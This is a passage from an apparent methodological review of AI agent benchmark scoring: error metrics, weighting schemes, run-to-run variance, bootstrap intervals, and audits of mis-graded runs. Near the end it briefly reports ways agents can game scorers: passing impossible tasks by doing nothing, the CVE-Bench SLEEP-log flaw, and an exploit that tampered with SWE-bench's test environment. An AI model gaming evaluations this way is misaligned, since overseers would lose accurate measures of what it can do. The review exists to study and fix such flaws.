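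| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 13.7% | 4.3 | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.4% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 23.6% | 2.5 | 14.7% |

Exact match and sMAPE rank models and prompts in mostly the same order. The rank correlation between them was −0.82 on Test of Time and −0.92 on TempTabQA. It is negative because better answers raise the exact-match score and lower the error.

Much of this agreement follows from how sMAPE is calculated. An exactly correct answer has an error of zero, so on the same questions sMAPE equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by their average error. A model that gets 80% exactly right can't have an sMAPE above 20%. The two metrics can diverge more as accuracy falls, which suggests that sMAPE will add more information on hard estimation tasks than on ones that agents have nearly solved.

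The only change in the ranking is that Qwen2.5-14B moves from third place to first. Abbood and colleagues link this to its training in mathematics and structured data, and recommend it over Llama-3.3-70B when large errors are harmful. The rule for unparseable answers is a more likely explanation for the move.

Nearly 10% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers could not be parsed, and each counted as a 100% error. If parsing failures were spread evenly over the question types, they account for about 10 points of Llama's 11.5% average error and about 2 points of Qwen2.5-14B's 8.4%. The average error on parsed answers would then be around 2% for Llama and nearly 7% for Qwen. Llama's numbers were probably more accurate, but its overall error was higher because it more often failed to give a number in the right form.

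The metric needs a penalty for missing numbers, because otherwise a model could improve its score by refusing hard questions. But reports should show how much that penalty adds to the average. A reader who sees an average error of 11.5% will assume the answers are somewhat off, when most of that figure may come from answers the scorer couldn't read.

On the arithmetic questions, Llama-3.1-8B with worked examples did no better on sMAPE than giving the same answer every time. The model scored 23.7%, while the baselines in Abbood and colleagues' appendix scored 24.3% for always giving the average answer and 23.1% for always giving the median. This suggests that an sMAPE of around 20% is not low, although Abbood and colleagues also describe it as low for models that get only about 20% of answers exactly right.

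### Answers that are off by one

The most common error on both data sets was an answer off by exactly one unit, which accounted for 11.6% of the errors on Test of Time and 49.5% on TempTabQA. Many of these errors came from questions about durations, where the right answer can depend on whether the first or last day counts. On Test of Time, three types of duration question made up 39% of the questions and 73% of the off-by-one errors.

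Some of these answers may be reasonable. If a table lists an actor's birth year as 1960 and the year they won an award as 2000, the actor was 39 or 40 at the time. Exact match gives one of these ages full credit and the other none.

Abbood and colleagues argue that sMAPE weights one-year errors adequately. This is true for people's ages, since 39 against 40 gives an error of only 1.3%. But if the reference duration of a marriage is one year and the model answers two, the error is 33.3%, and if the reference is zero and the model answers one, it is 100%. The ambiguity about how to count years is the same in each case, and a benchmark can address it directly by accepting both answers or by asking for the difference between the calendar years.

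### The ranking under MASE

MASE ranked the models very differently from exact match, with a rank correlation of only around 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B, which came last on exact match, came second on MASE, behind the larger Llama. Abbood and colleagues note that the Llama models were the only ones not trained on synthetic data, and suspect that such training distorts a model's estimates of which dates and durations are plausible.

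Before drawing that conclusion, it's worth checking the calculation. The paper describes MASE as the error divided by the mean absolute deviation of the data, as in the formula given earlier. The formula it prints is different:

MASE = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − rᵢ| / |rᵢ − r̄|.

This formula divides each error by the distance between that question's reference and the mean, so errors on different questions are not on a common scale. If the reference is close to the mean, even a small error gives a very large result. If it equals the mean, the formula divides by zero.

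The published numbers fit the printed formula better than the description. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2018 when asked for the year the racing driver Jenson Button first won the championship. The reference was 2009, and the paper gives the scaled error as 5.12, so it divided the nine-year miss by about 1.76 years. Under the description, the years in the reference answers would lie less than two years from their mean on average, which is hard to believe for questions about Wikipedia biographies and events. Under the printed formula, the mean year only has to be about 2007 or 2011.

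The baseline scores are also inconsistent with the description. If the scorer divides by the mean absolute deviation of the correct answers to the questions it is scoring, no constant answer can score below 0.5, because that deviation is at most twice the average error of the best constant. Yet on one subset of Test of Time, always answering the mean scored 0.26 and always answering the median scored 0.04.

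If the printed formula produced the results, Qwen's nine-year miss would have scored only about 0.3 on a question whose answer was 1975. A few questions with typical answers can then dominate an average. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.37 or less in seven of its eight runs and 8.72 in the other. On TempTabQA, answers that were too high had an average scaled error of 48, with a standard deviation of 335.

Another problem with the ranking is that Abbood and colleagues left out unparseable answers, because MASE has no upper limit and so no natural penalty for them. The two Llama models, which came first and second on MASE, had the most answers left out. The explanation about synthetic data could still be right, but this ranking is weak evidence for it.

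None of this is a criticism of MASE as Hyndman and Koehler defined it. Dividing by one average for each group of similar questions avoids the unstable denominators, but a benchmark's designers would still have to decide which questions count as similar. Abbood and colleagues grouped answers by unit, but answers in years could be ages below 100 or calendar years near 2000, so they used a clustering method to separate the two.

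### Tasks that suit sMAPE

sMAPE works best for estimates of positive quantities that have a true zero and vary widely in size, such as populations, revenues, distances and energy use. On these, being off by a factor of two means roughly the same thing whether the reference is a thousand or a billion, and the ceiling limits the damage from a single wild answer.

Symmetric percentage error is a poor choice when the reference can be zero or negative, or when the zero is arbitrary, as with calendar years, map coordinates and Celsius temperatures. For those answers, the absolute error in days, kilometres or degrees is easier to understand, and dividing it by the typical spread of the answers makes errors in different units comparable.

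Symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) is also a poor fit for questions with one exact numerical answer. On the Treasury question with the misread digit, the wrong balance would have an sMAPE of about 0.000015%, which looks almost perfect.

Researchers who use sMAPE in a benchmark should print the formula, report the share of unparseable answers separately, and give the score of a constant guess. The constant guess is a necessary baseline because an error of 20% may be impressive on one set of questions but no better than always guessing the median on another.

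## How should unlike scores be combined?

Creators of a benchmark whose answers include names, lists and estimates usually report one overall score, so they have to combine exact match, F1 and some measure of error. Subtracting sMAPE from 1 turns the error into a score, and all three measures then run from 0 to 1. They are then easy to average, but a score of 0.75 means something different on each.

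Suppose the true values on the estimation tasks lie between 60 and 140, and an agent answers 100 every time. Its largest error is 25%, when the true value is 60 (a difference of 40 divided by a sum of 160). If the score is one minus the error, the agent gets at least 0.75 on every task without reading the questions, and averages about 0.90 if the true values are spread evenly across the range. An agent that guesses blindly at file names or account numbers scores almost zero on exact match.

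KramaBench's rule for estimates has the same weakness as sMAPE. Lai and colleagues convert the relative error (RAE) to a score of 1/(1 + RAE). Whenever the true value isn't zero, an answer of 0 has a relative error of 1 and so scores 0.5.

### Scoring against a baseline

The usual repair is to measure each score from what a simple baseline earns on the same tasks. If *s* is the agent's score and *b* the baseline's, then

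rescaled score = (s − b)/(1 − b).

The baseline now gets 0 and a perfect agent still gets 1. With a baseline of 0.90, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.5. A raw score of 0.75 becomes −1.5 because the agent did worse than the constant guess. A fair baseline uses no information about the individual question. It can be the median of the reference answers for estimates and the most common answer for exact match.

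Some developers set the top of the scale at a strong result instead of a perfect score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each benchmark between a lower and an upper reference score. The developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, so combined scores are comparable only if they use the same references.

*1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, divides the improvement by the baseline score. This produces odd weights, because an agent that raises accuracy from 0.90 to a perfect 1 improves by 11%, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 improves by 100%.

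*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tabular data, scales the scores on each task so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The scale therefore depends on which models are included, and adding a weak model can reverse the order of two stronger ones, as the next example shows.

### One set of results, two winners

Consider a benchmark with 60 exact-match tasks, 20 lists and 20 estimates.

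| Task type | Number of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lists (F1) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimates (1 − sMAPE) | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mean, every task equal | | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mean, every type equal | | 0.73 | 0.68 |

B scores higher overall if every task counts equally, but A does if every task type counts equally. A leads whenever exact match carries less than about 56% of the total weight and the rest is split evenly between lists and estimates.

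Best-to-worst scaling makes this more fragile. When only A and B are compared, the better agent on each type gets 1 and the other gets 0, so B leads by 0.60 to 0.40 when tasks count equally. Adding a third agent that scores 0.10 on exact match, 0.60 on lists and 0.70 on estimates puts A ahead by 0.88 to 0.75, even though the third agent is worse than both on every type.

Rescaling against a fixed baseline avoids that problem but also changes the weights. If the constant guess scores 0.90 on the estimates, A's rescaled score there is 0 and B's is −1.5. With the other two types unchanged and every task counted equally, A now leads by 0.46 to 0.20. The formula divides by 0.10, so each raw point on the estimates counts ten times as much as before.

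Some benchmarks limit this effect by capping scores. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), in which agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, keeps each task's score between −1 and 1 because tasks with a small gap between the baseline and the upper reference would otherwise dominate. A lower limit of −1 on the scores for estimates would cut A's lead to 0.46 against 0.30. A lower limit of 0 would put B ahead, 0.50 to 0.46, because an agent that did worse than a constant guess would get the same score as one that matched it.

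A baseline is therefore useful for defining what zero means, but it can't determine how many correct file names should count as much as one good estimate. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own combined score, which it presents as a descriptive summary because rescaling alone doesn't make measures comparable.

### Weights in KramaBench and DataSciBench

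KramaBench weights every task equally, so its 30 legal tasks count for more than three times as much as its 9 biomedical ones. In the 2026 paper, the two best systems both run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The single agent scored 55.83%, and the system that adds agents to review its work scored 55.37%. If the six domains counted equally, the order would reverse, and the system with reviewers would score 52.8% to the single agent's 52.5%. Neither gap is strong evidence that one system is better, since each system's score had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points over three runs.

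*DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed weights to combine scores on a benchmark of 222 data-science prompts. The completion rate carries 65% of the final score. It gives two points for a step done as instructed, one for a step that succeeds without complying fully, and none for a failed or missing step. The other seven components carry 5% each: the share of runs in which every step passed, a model's rating of the charts, and five more specific checks. The paper labels these checks F1 to F5, but they are unrelated to the F1 measure.

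The formula's 65% and 5% weights are unexplained, and the effective weights differ from the stated ones. GPT-4o's component scores produce its published total of 64.51 only if the chart rating of 3.91 is not converted to a percentage, while other scores, such as 68.44, are percentages. The chart rating's nominal 5% weight therefore adds only 0.2 points. Three of the eight components also concern charts, so one bad chart can lower an agent's total several times.

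The choice of weights can change the order of models with close scores. GPT-4 Turbo beats GPT-4o-mini by 54.65 to 54.18 in the published ranking. A plain average of the seven components that are percentages would put GPT-4o-mini ahead, 55.3 to 54.8.

### What could justify a set of weights

The best justification for a set of weights is how the agent will be used. If a company's analysts mostly look up exact figures and occasionally need a forecast, the company has a reason to give exact match most of the weight. It might instead weight tasks by how serious a mistake would be, which could make a rare forecast matter more than dozens of lookups. A public benchmark has many users with different needs, so no single set of weights will suit them all.

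Equal weights are the common default, and *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* defends them only as a transparent one. That defence is reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether to weight tasks or task types equally. Weighting tasks equally makes the result depend on how many tasks of each type the creators wrote, which may only reflect how easy each type was to write. Weighting types equally makes each list or estimate task in the example count three times as much as an exact-match task.

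*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) puts every measure on a scale with the same mean and spread, then lets users weight each measure by how important they think it is. The rescaling prevents a measure from dominating only because its numbers vary more, but it also enlarges small differences on measures where all systems do about equally well.

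*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) plots which model leads as the weights change. On an image benchmark, this showed that a model with a poor overall rank could be the best choice for certain kinds of task. For the two agents above, the equivalent is to publish the three scores and the 56% threshold, so that readers can see which agent suits their work. If a benchmark needs a single headline number, its creators should fix the weights before they see any results, since otherwise they could choose the winner.

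### Should tool use have its own score?

None of the answer scores measures how an agent used its tools. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, present a framework called TRACE that scores this separately. As the agent works, TRACE builds an "evidence bank" of every tool call, its input and its output. A language model then uses the bank to judge three things:

- **Efficiency** is the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needed. TRACE computes it only for runs with a correct answer.
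- **Hallucination** is the share of steps in which the agent's written thought contains something that the earlier evidence doesn't support.
- **Adaptivity** is the share of tool failures after which the agent recognises the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

The framework has no reference route, because Kim and colleagues found that requests with one official route often had other valid ones. The same problem affects the many measures that compare an agent's calls with an expected sequence, including TerraBench's tool-use score. Suppose the reference route searches for a file, opens it and runs some code, while the agent does all of this in one piece of code. The agent has used one of the three reference tools and no others, so its F1 for tool choice is 0.5, even if its answer is correct.

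To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took valid runs from GTA, a benchmark for tool-using agents, and planted flaws such as needless calls and unsupported thoughts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TRACE classified 94.2% of steps correctly for efficiency, compared with 81.5% when the same model read the whole trace without the bank. The gain was smaller for hallucination (95.4% against 94.4%), and TRACE did slightly worse for adaptivity. Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so these figures may be too high.

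Another test used valid runs that made the same calls in different orders. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE's efficiency results were 98.7% accurate, compared with 77.3% for PIPA, an earlier method. This shows that TRACE tolerates reordering, but it is weaker evidence about routes that use different tools. PIPA checks each step against earlier steps instead of a reference route, so the test doesn't measure how much a single reference route would lower a good agent's score.

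On real runs, the separate scores differed between models with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had an accuracy of about 52% or 53%, but TRACE rated GPT-4.1's adaptivity at 81% and o3-mini's at 63%, averaged over four judges. That difference could still be due to chance, because o3-mini's published results are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that it met only 22 tool failures.

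The definitions cause trouble in a mixed benchmark. Kim and colleagues count any thought the agent drew from memory as a hallucination, even if it is true. Read literally, this would make most of a correct solution to the rope problem a hallucination, since the mechanics comes from memory. The efficiency score also treats a call that double-checks a result as waste, because the agent could reach the answer without it, so an agent could raise its score by not checking its work.

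Adding such scores to the answer score would be a mistake. Mistral-7B scored 99.9% on hallucination, where higher means fewer hallucinations, but answered only 1.5% of tasks correctly because it tended to stop when it couldn't proceed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.9% on hallucination and answered 19.5% of tasks correctly. A simple average gives both models 50.7%, although Llama solved more than ten times as many tasks.

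Scoring an agent against a reference route is fair when the route is part of the job, as when a bank's agent has to confirm a customer's identity before moving money. For other tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues describe the less restrictive option of running the agent's tool calls and judging their results.

As a compromise, Lai and colleagues listed the functions that any correct solution to a KramaBench task should contain, in any order, and had a model judge what share of them appears in the agent's code. This pipeline score doesn't follow the answer score closely. In *OGDA*, the new system had the best answer score with each of three models but never the best pipeline score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat its rival DatawiseAgent by 73.0% to 56.8% on answers but lost by 49.8% to 52.9% on pipelines. Either some good solutions skip listed steps or the judging model fails to detect steps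 that are present. Both are reasons to report the pipeline score separately and use it to look for faults.

### Missing answers and timeouts

Some runs end without an answer because the agent crashes or runs out of time. *When Agents Fail* (2026) divides by the number of scheduled attempts, so these runs stay in the average and lower it. *TML-Bench* instead takes the median of each agent's first five successful runs. An agent that succeeds five times in twenty can score the same as one that succeeds every time. *1GC-7RC* at least reports the share of valid runs beside the score, so a reader can tell two such agents apart.

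Counting a missing answer as a failure is usually right, since the user gets no answer. The time limit then becomes part of what the benchmark measures. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents 120 seconds per GAIA question and counted every timeout as wrong, so an agent that needed three minutes would fail even if its answer would have been right. If the test's own servers caused the failure, repeating the run is fairer, provided that the rule is fixed in advance and applies to every agent.

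Rescaling can make a missing estimate count too heavily. Its raw score of 0 becomes −9 when the baseline is 0.90, so one timeout in 20 estimates would lower the average for that type by 0.45 compared with a baseline guess. Giving missing estimates a rescaled score of 0, the same as the baseline, avoids this. The number of missing answers should then appear beside the score, because they no longer lower the average much.

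A total can also leave out whole tasks. The main totals in the 2026 KramaBench paper match the domain scores only if astronomy has 10 tasks instead of 12, though some older single-run results there match with all 12. Counting the other two tasks as failures would lower the leading system's score from 55.8% to 54.8%, a bigger change than the gap between first and second place.

### Repeated runs

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 traces. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls the randomness of the model's word choices, but setting it to zero didn't remove the variation, partly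 because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model.

An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is on each task. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is more useful to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best one, and pass^5 to someone who has to rely on every attempt.

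According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis implies that it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. These figures fit a standard formula, in which each agent needs about 16σ²/*d*² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of *d* points. Here σ, the standard deviation between runs, is about 1.5 points.

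Smaller benchmarks need more runs because each task has a larger effect on the total. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, close to that of KramaBench's two leading systems. Detecting a one-point gain would then take about 180 runs per agent.

A lead from one run can nearly disappear when the test is repeated. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054, partly because it was ahead by 0.300 on a single task. After repeated runs, the lead was 0.0035, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

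### Confidence intervals that resample questions

More runs can't make up for a small set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in an agent's answers to a given question from the noise in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Repeating the test reduces only the first. If σ_b² is the variance between questions, σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same question, *n* the number of questions and *T* the number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

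σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

If an agent scores 50% on 100 questions and differences between questions account for 60% of the variance (within the range measured on GAIA), one run gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it to 4.0, and even 64 runs leave it at 3.9.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mustahsan and colleagues use a simpler formula that treats all *nT* answers as independent. For 64 runs, it gives a standard error of 0.6 points, about a sixth of the right value. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model scores, warns against this mistake and cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones.

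The bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data, avoids the problem if it resamples whole questions. For the benchmark with agents A and B, it works like this:

1. Draw 60 exact-match questions, 20 lists and 20 estimates at random from their own types, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take all of A's runs and all of B's runs.
3. Recalculate the scores for each type, any baseline, the combined score and the difference between A and B.
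4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Pairing the two agents' answers to each question cancels some of the variation in difficulty, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Even with pairing, B's one-point lead in the equal-task average would still be within the margin of error. If B solved all 30 exact-match tasks that A solved and six more, which is the pattern that gives the least noise, the exact-match tasks alone would put about 4.5 points of uncertainty on either side of that lead.

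Weights also affect the interval, because a small group of questions with a large weight adds a lot of noise. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate this with two models tested on sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A gets 100 right on the smallest set and model B gets 115, and they tie on the other two. With equal weights on the three sets, the bootstrap interval for A's score minus B's runs from −0.059 to 0.0097. This includes zero, so the result doesn't settle which model is better.

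Longjohn and colleagues get a clear win for B by adding prior information worth about 4,000 answers per model. But that prior assumes an accuracy of 52.5% for B and 50% for A, so the extra certainty comes from the assumption. Establishing the same thing from a benchmark's results requires more questions in the small set.

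## How often do automatic scorers misjudge agent runs?

The confidence intervals in a results table account for chance in the choice of questions and in the agent's behaviour, but they are calculated as if every verdict were right. Since 2025, several groups have checked the verdicts on published agent runs by reading the traces or repeating the grading. They found successful runs marked as failures and failed runs marked as successes. No single error rate applies to all agent benchmarks, because a sample of failures from one benchmark contained no wrong verdicts, while on another most of one agent's failures were misjudged.

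### A check of 150 failed runs

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and asked whether each agent had really failed. The agents operated websites or desktop software, and scripts checked the results, for example by inspecting a database record or matching the text of an answer.

Each run received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task (one that no agent could have completed) or unclear (too little evidence to decide).

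| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites, with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
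| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. False negatives made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%.

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching was too strict. For example, it rejected an agent that had correctly identified the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHA pages and search engines that no longer worked. OSWorld had both problems, including a task that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

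The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five errors in 23 runs are consistent with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%, and zero errors in 24 runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 14%.

These figures are also shares of failed runs, not of all runs. If an agent fails 60 tasks out of 100 and a tenth of those failures are false negatives, its score is about six points too low. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, so their audit can't show whether false positives offset some of that error.

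### Who decided that a verdict was wrong

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read all 150 traces independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. A label became final if both human groups agreed on it, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label the two models had agreed on.

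| Raters | Runs | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models | 150 | 92.7% | 0.71 |
| The two human groups | 104 | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| One model and one human group | 104 | 76.0–81.7% | 0.19–0.32 |

Dong and colleagues describe the 104 runs as a stress set and warn that its figures don't represent agreement in general. But the runs were hard mainly because the causes of failure were hard to identify. The two models disagreed on the verdict in only 11 of the 150 runs, all among the 104. They therefore agreed on about 89% of the 104, more than either model agreed with either group of people. This suggests the models may share some mistakes, which matters for the 46 labels that no person checked.

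The error rate also depends on who reads the traces. On the 104 shared runs, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the benchmark verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. The confidence interval around 15.3% covers only sampling error, not disagreement between readers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, Claude found 6 instead of 10, and the kappa between the two models fell to 0.60. A benchmark that publishes only text logs may look more accurate than it is, because auditors can't see some of the successes that its scoring script missed.

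Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. The most common single cause was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 failures. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page stayed the same. Planning errors together accounted for 43 failures, and only 17 came from carrying out a reasonable plan badly, such as by clicking in the wrong place. These diagnoses are less reliable than the verdicts, since the two models agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.41).

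### Grading errors matter more for strong agents

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. It is one of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team at Princeton University runs. In December 2025, the team published a post called *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's own harness and 78% in a different one based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The team then graded eight disputed tasks by hand, accepted the agent's answer to each, and removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. About 36 points of the improvement came from the new harness and about 18 from fixing the grading.

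Scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard are consistent with 45 tasks, so 78% means 35 passes and 10 failures. The corrected score is 42 out of 44. Of the ten original failures, then, seven were apparently false negatives, one came from the broken task and only two were genuine. (One of the eight regraded tasks must already have counted as a pass for the totals to fit.)

Some of the false negatives came from a poorly chosen tolerance. When building the benchmark, the team ran each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results to set the range of acceptable answers. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference would fail an agent. Other false negatives came from questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

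The team hadn't noticed these problems when the best agents scored about 20%. Strong agents lose more points to strict scoring and have fewer genuine failures, so scoring errors make up a larger share of their recorded failures. If a scorer rejects 5% of correct answers, an agent that gets 20 of 100 tasks right will have 81 marked as failures, one of them wrongly. About half of the failure verdicts are wrong for an agent that gets 95 right. Reading the traces of runs marked as failures therefore becomes more useful as agents get close to solving a benchmark.

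The corrected score isn't comparable with the rest of the leaderboard, because HAL regraded only one run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness is still listed at 62%, which is fairly compared with Opus 4.5's automatic score of 78%. The post also doesn't mention rechecking the passes.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a newer physics benchmark, had a lower error rate. Its task writers read traces from GPT-6 Astra, and reviewers checked their reports. They found that the scorer had wrongly failed nine of 168 runs. That is 5.4% of all runs, so the percentage of failed runs that were misjudged must be higher.

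### Episodes that never reached the grader

HAL also tests agents on the airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. It ran nine models in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data in the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. This could mean that a general-purpose harness performs worse at specialised work.

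Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a different explanation. τ-bench checks the database only when an episode formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sends a closing message and exits, so unless it has transferred the customer, the check often never runs. HAL recorded these unchecked episodes as zeros. The check ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

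Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded episodes and applied τ-bench's rule to the results. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the two tied overall. With o4-mini, for example, Generalist rose from 0.18 to 0.38, compared with 0.41 for Tool-Calling. Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, though by three points or less with five of them.

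Most of Generalist's gain to 0.43 came from tasks that only require looking something up, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged at the end. The new score therefore doesn't mean that Generalist served 43% of the customers well. The same weakness lets an agent pass impossible tasks by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The 23 newly passed episodes in that group are the best evidence of lost credit, because each one contains the required change. The regrade makes the comparison between the harnesses fairer, but only by applying the same lenient rule to both.

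Some benchmark tasks are also flawed. According to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

Liu tested the replay method on episodes that the grader had already scored. The replay matched 97% of the grader's verdicts for Tool-Calling and 84% for Generalist. In nearly all the Generalist mismatches, the grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so 0.43 may be slightly too low. Liu also corrected an earlier version of the audit that had misclassified 73 graded episodes as ungraded.

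The HAL team reproduced Liu's findings and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but it left the published scores unchanged.

The same audit found that HAL's archive recorded the grader's steps as the agent's own actions in 68% of 2,334 τ-bench airline records. The grader runs the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct final state. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Someone reading these traces to check how the agent reached its answer could easily credit it with the grader's work.

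### Scorers that accept too much

In their work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured how far several faults distort scores. Most of the faults they measured make agents look better than they are:

| Benchmark | What the scorer accepts | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing on impossible tasks, or printing the whole database when the answer only has to appear somewhere in the reply | Up to 40% |
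| WebArena | Correct answers padded with irrelevant text, and empty replies to questions that have no answer | 1.4–5.2% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Programs that work on the tested inputs but fail on other shapes or memory layouts | 31% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | Any database query that contains a SLEEP command, even if the command never runs | 32.5% |

The τ-bench figure is the score a useless agent could get, so it doesn't measure how much real agents gained. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking programs that an AI system wrote, so it is more informative about published results.

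The CVE-Bench error involved a kind of attack in which the attacker sends the database a command to pause if a guess is correct, then uses the delay to learn what the database contains. The scorer only checked the log for the pause command, so agents could pass without making the attack work. A second flaw let agents reach a supposedly protected server directly, and fixing it lowered success rates by another 10%.

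The same benchmark can score agents both too high and too low. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that WebArena accepts some bad answers, while Dong and colleagues found that it rejects some good ones. The two error rates can't simply be subtracted, because one is a change in an overall score and the other is a share of failures. OSWorld mostly scores agents too low. Website changes made its Chrome section underestimate the agent UI-TARS by 28 percentage points.

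Expert review reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and discarded 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified took its 500 tasks from the rest, but a year later researchers found 26 whose tests still accepted wrong fixes. More recently, an exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the agent's code could tamper with the environment where the tests ran.

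Scores can also be too high because an agent has seen the answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) checked nine HAL set-ups for leaked test material and confirmed leaks in four. One was an airline agent called Few-Shot, whose file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. HAL removed the agent's results in December 2025, according to the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard.

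Yang and colleagues don't claim that the leaks raised any scores. Their caution is sensible, because Few-Shot beats Tool-Calling with five models and loses with four in Liu's regraded results. The leak was a good reason to remove the scores, but its effect on them isn't clear.

### When errors change the ranking

Scoring errors change rankings when they affect some agents more than others. Rejecting the same share of every agent's correct answers would lower all scores without changing their order. HAL's missing grades depended on how a harness ended its conversations, so they lowered Generalist's scores far more than Tool-Calling's. Grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons among 27 runs.

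Overly lenient scoring can have the same effect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors in 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified.

Updating a scorer creates another problem, because old and new results often stay on the same leaderboard. Liu studied this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by regrading saved runs with newer versions of its code:

- **Banking:** The update corrected grading errors, and its release notes warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
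- **Airline:** The update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without such a warning. Of 800 saved verdicts, 77 flipped, some in each direction, and two models swapped places.
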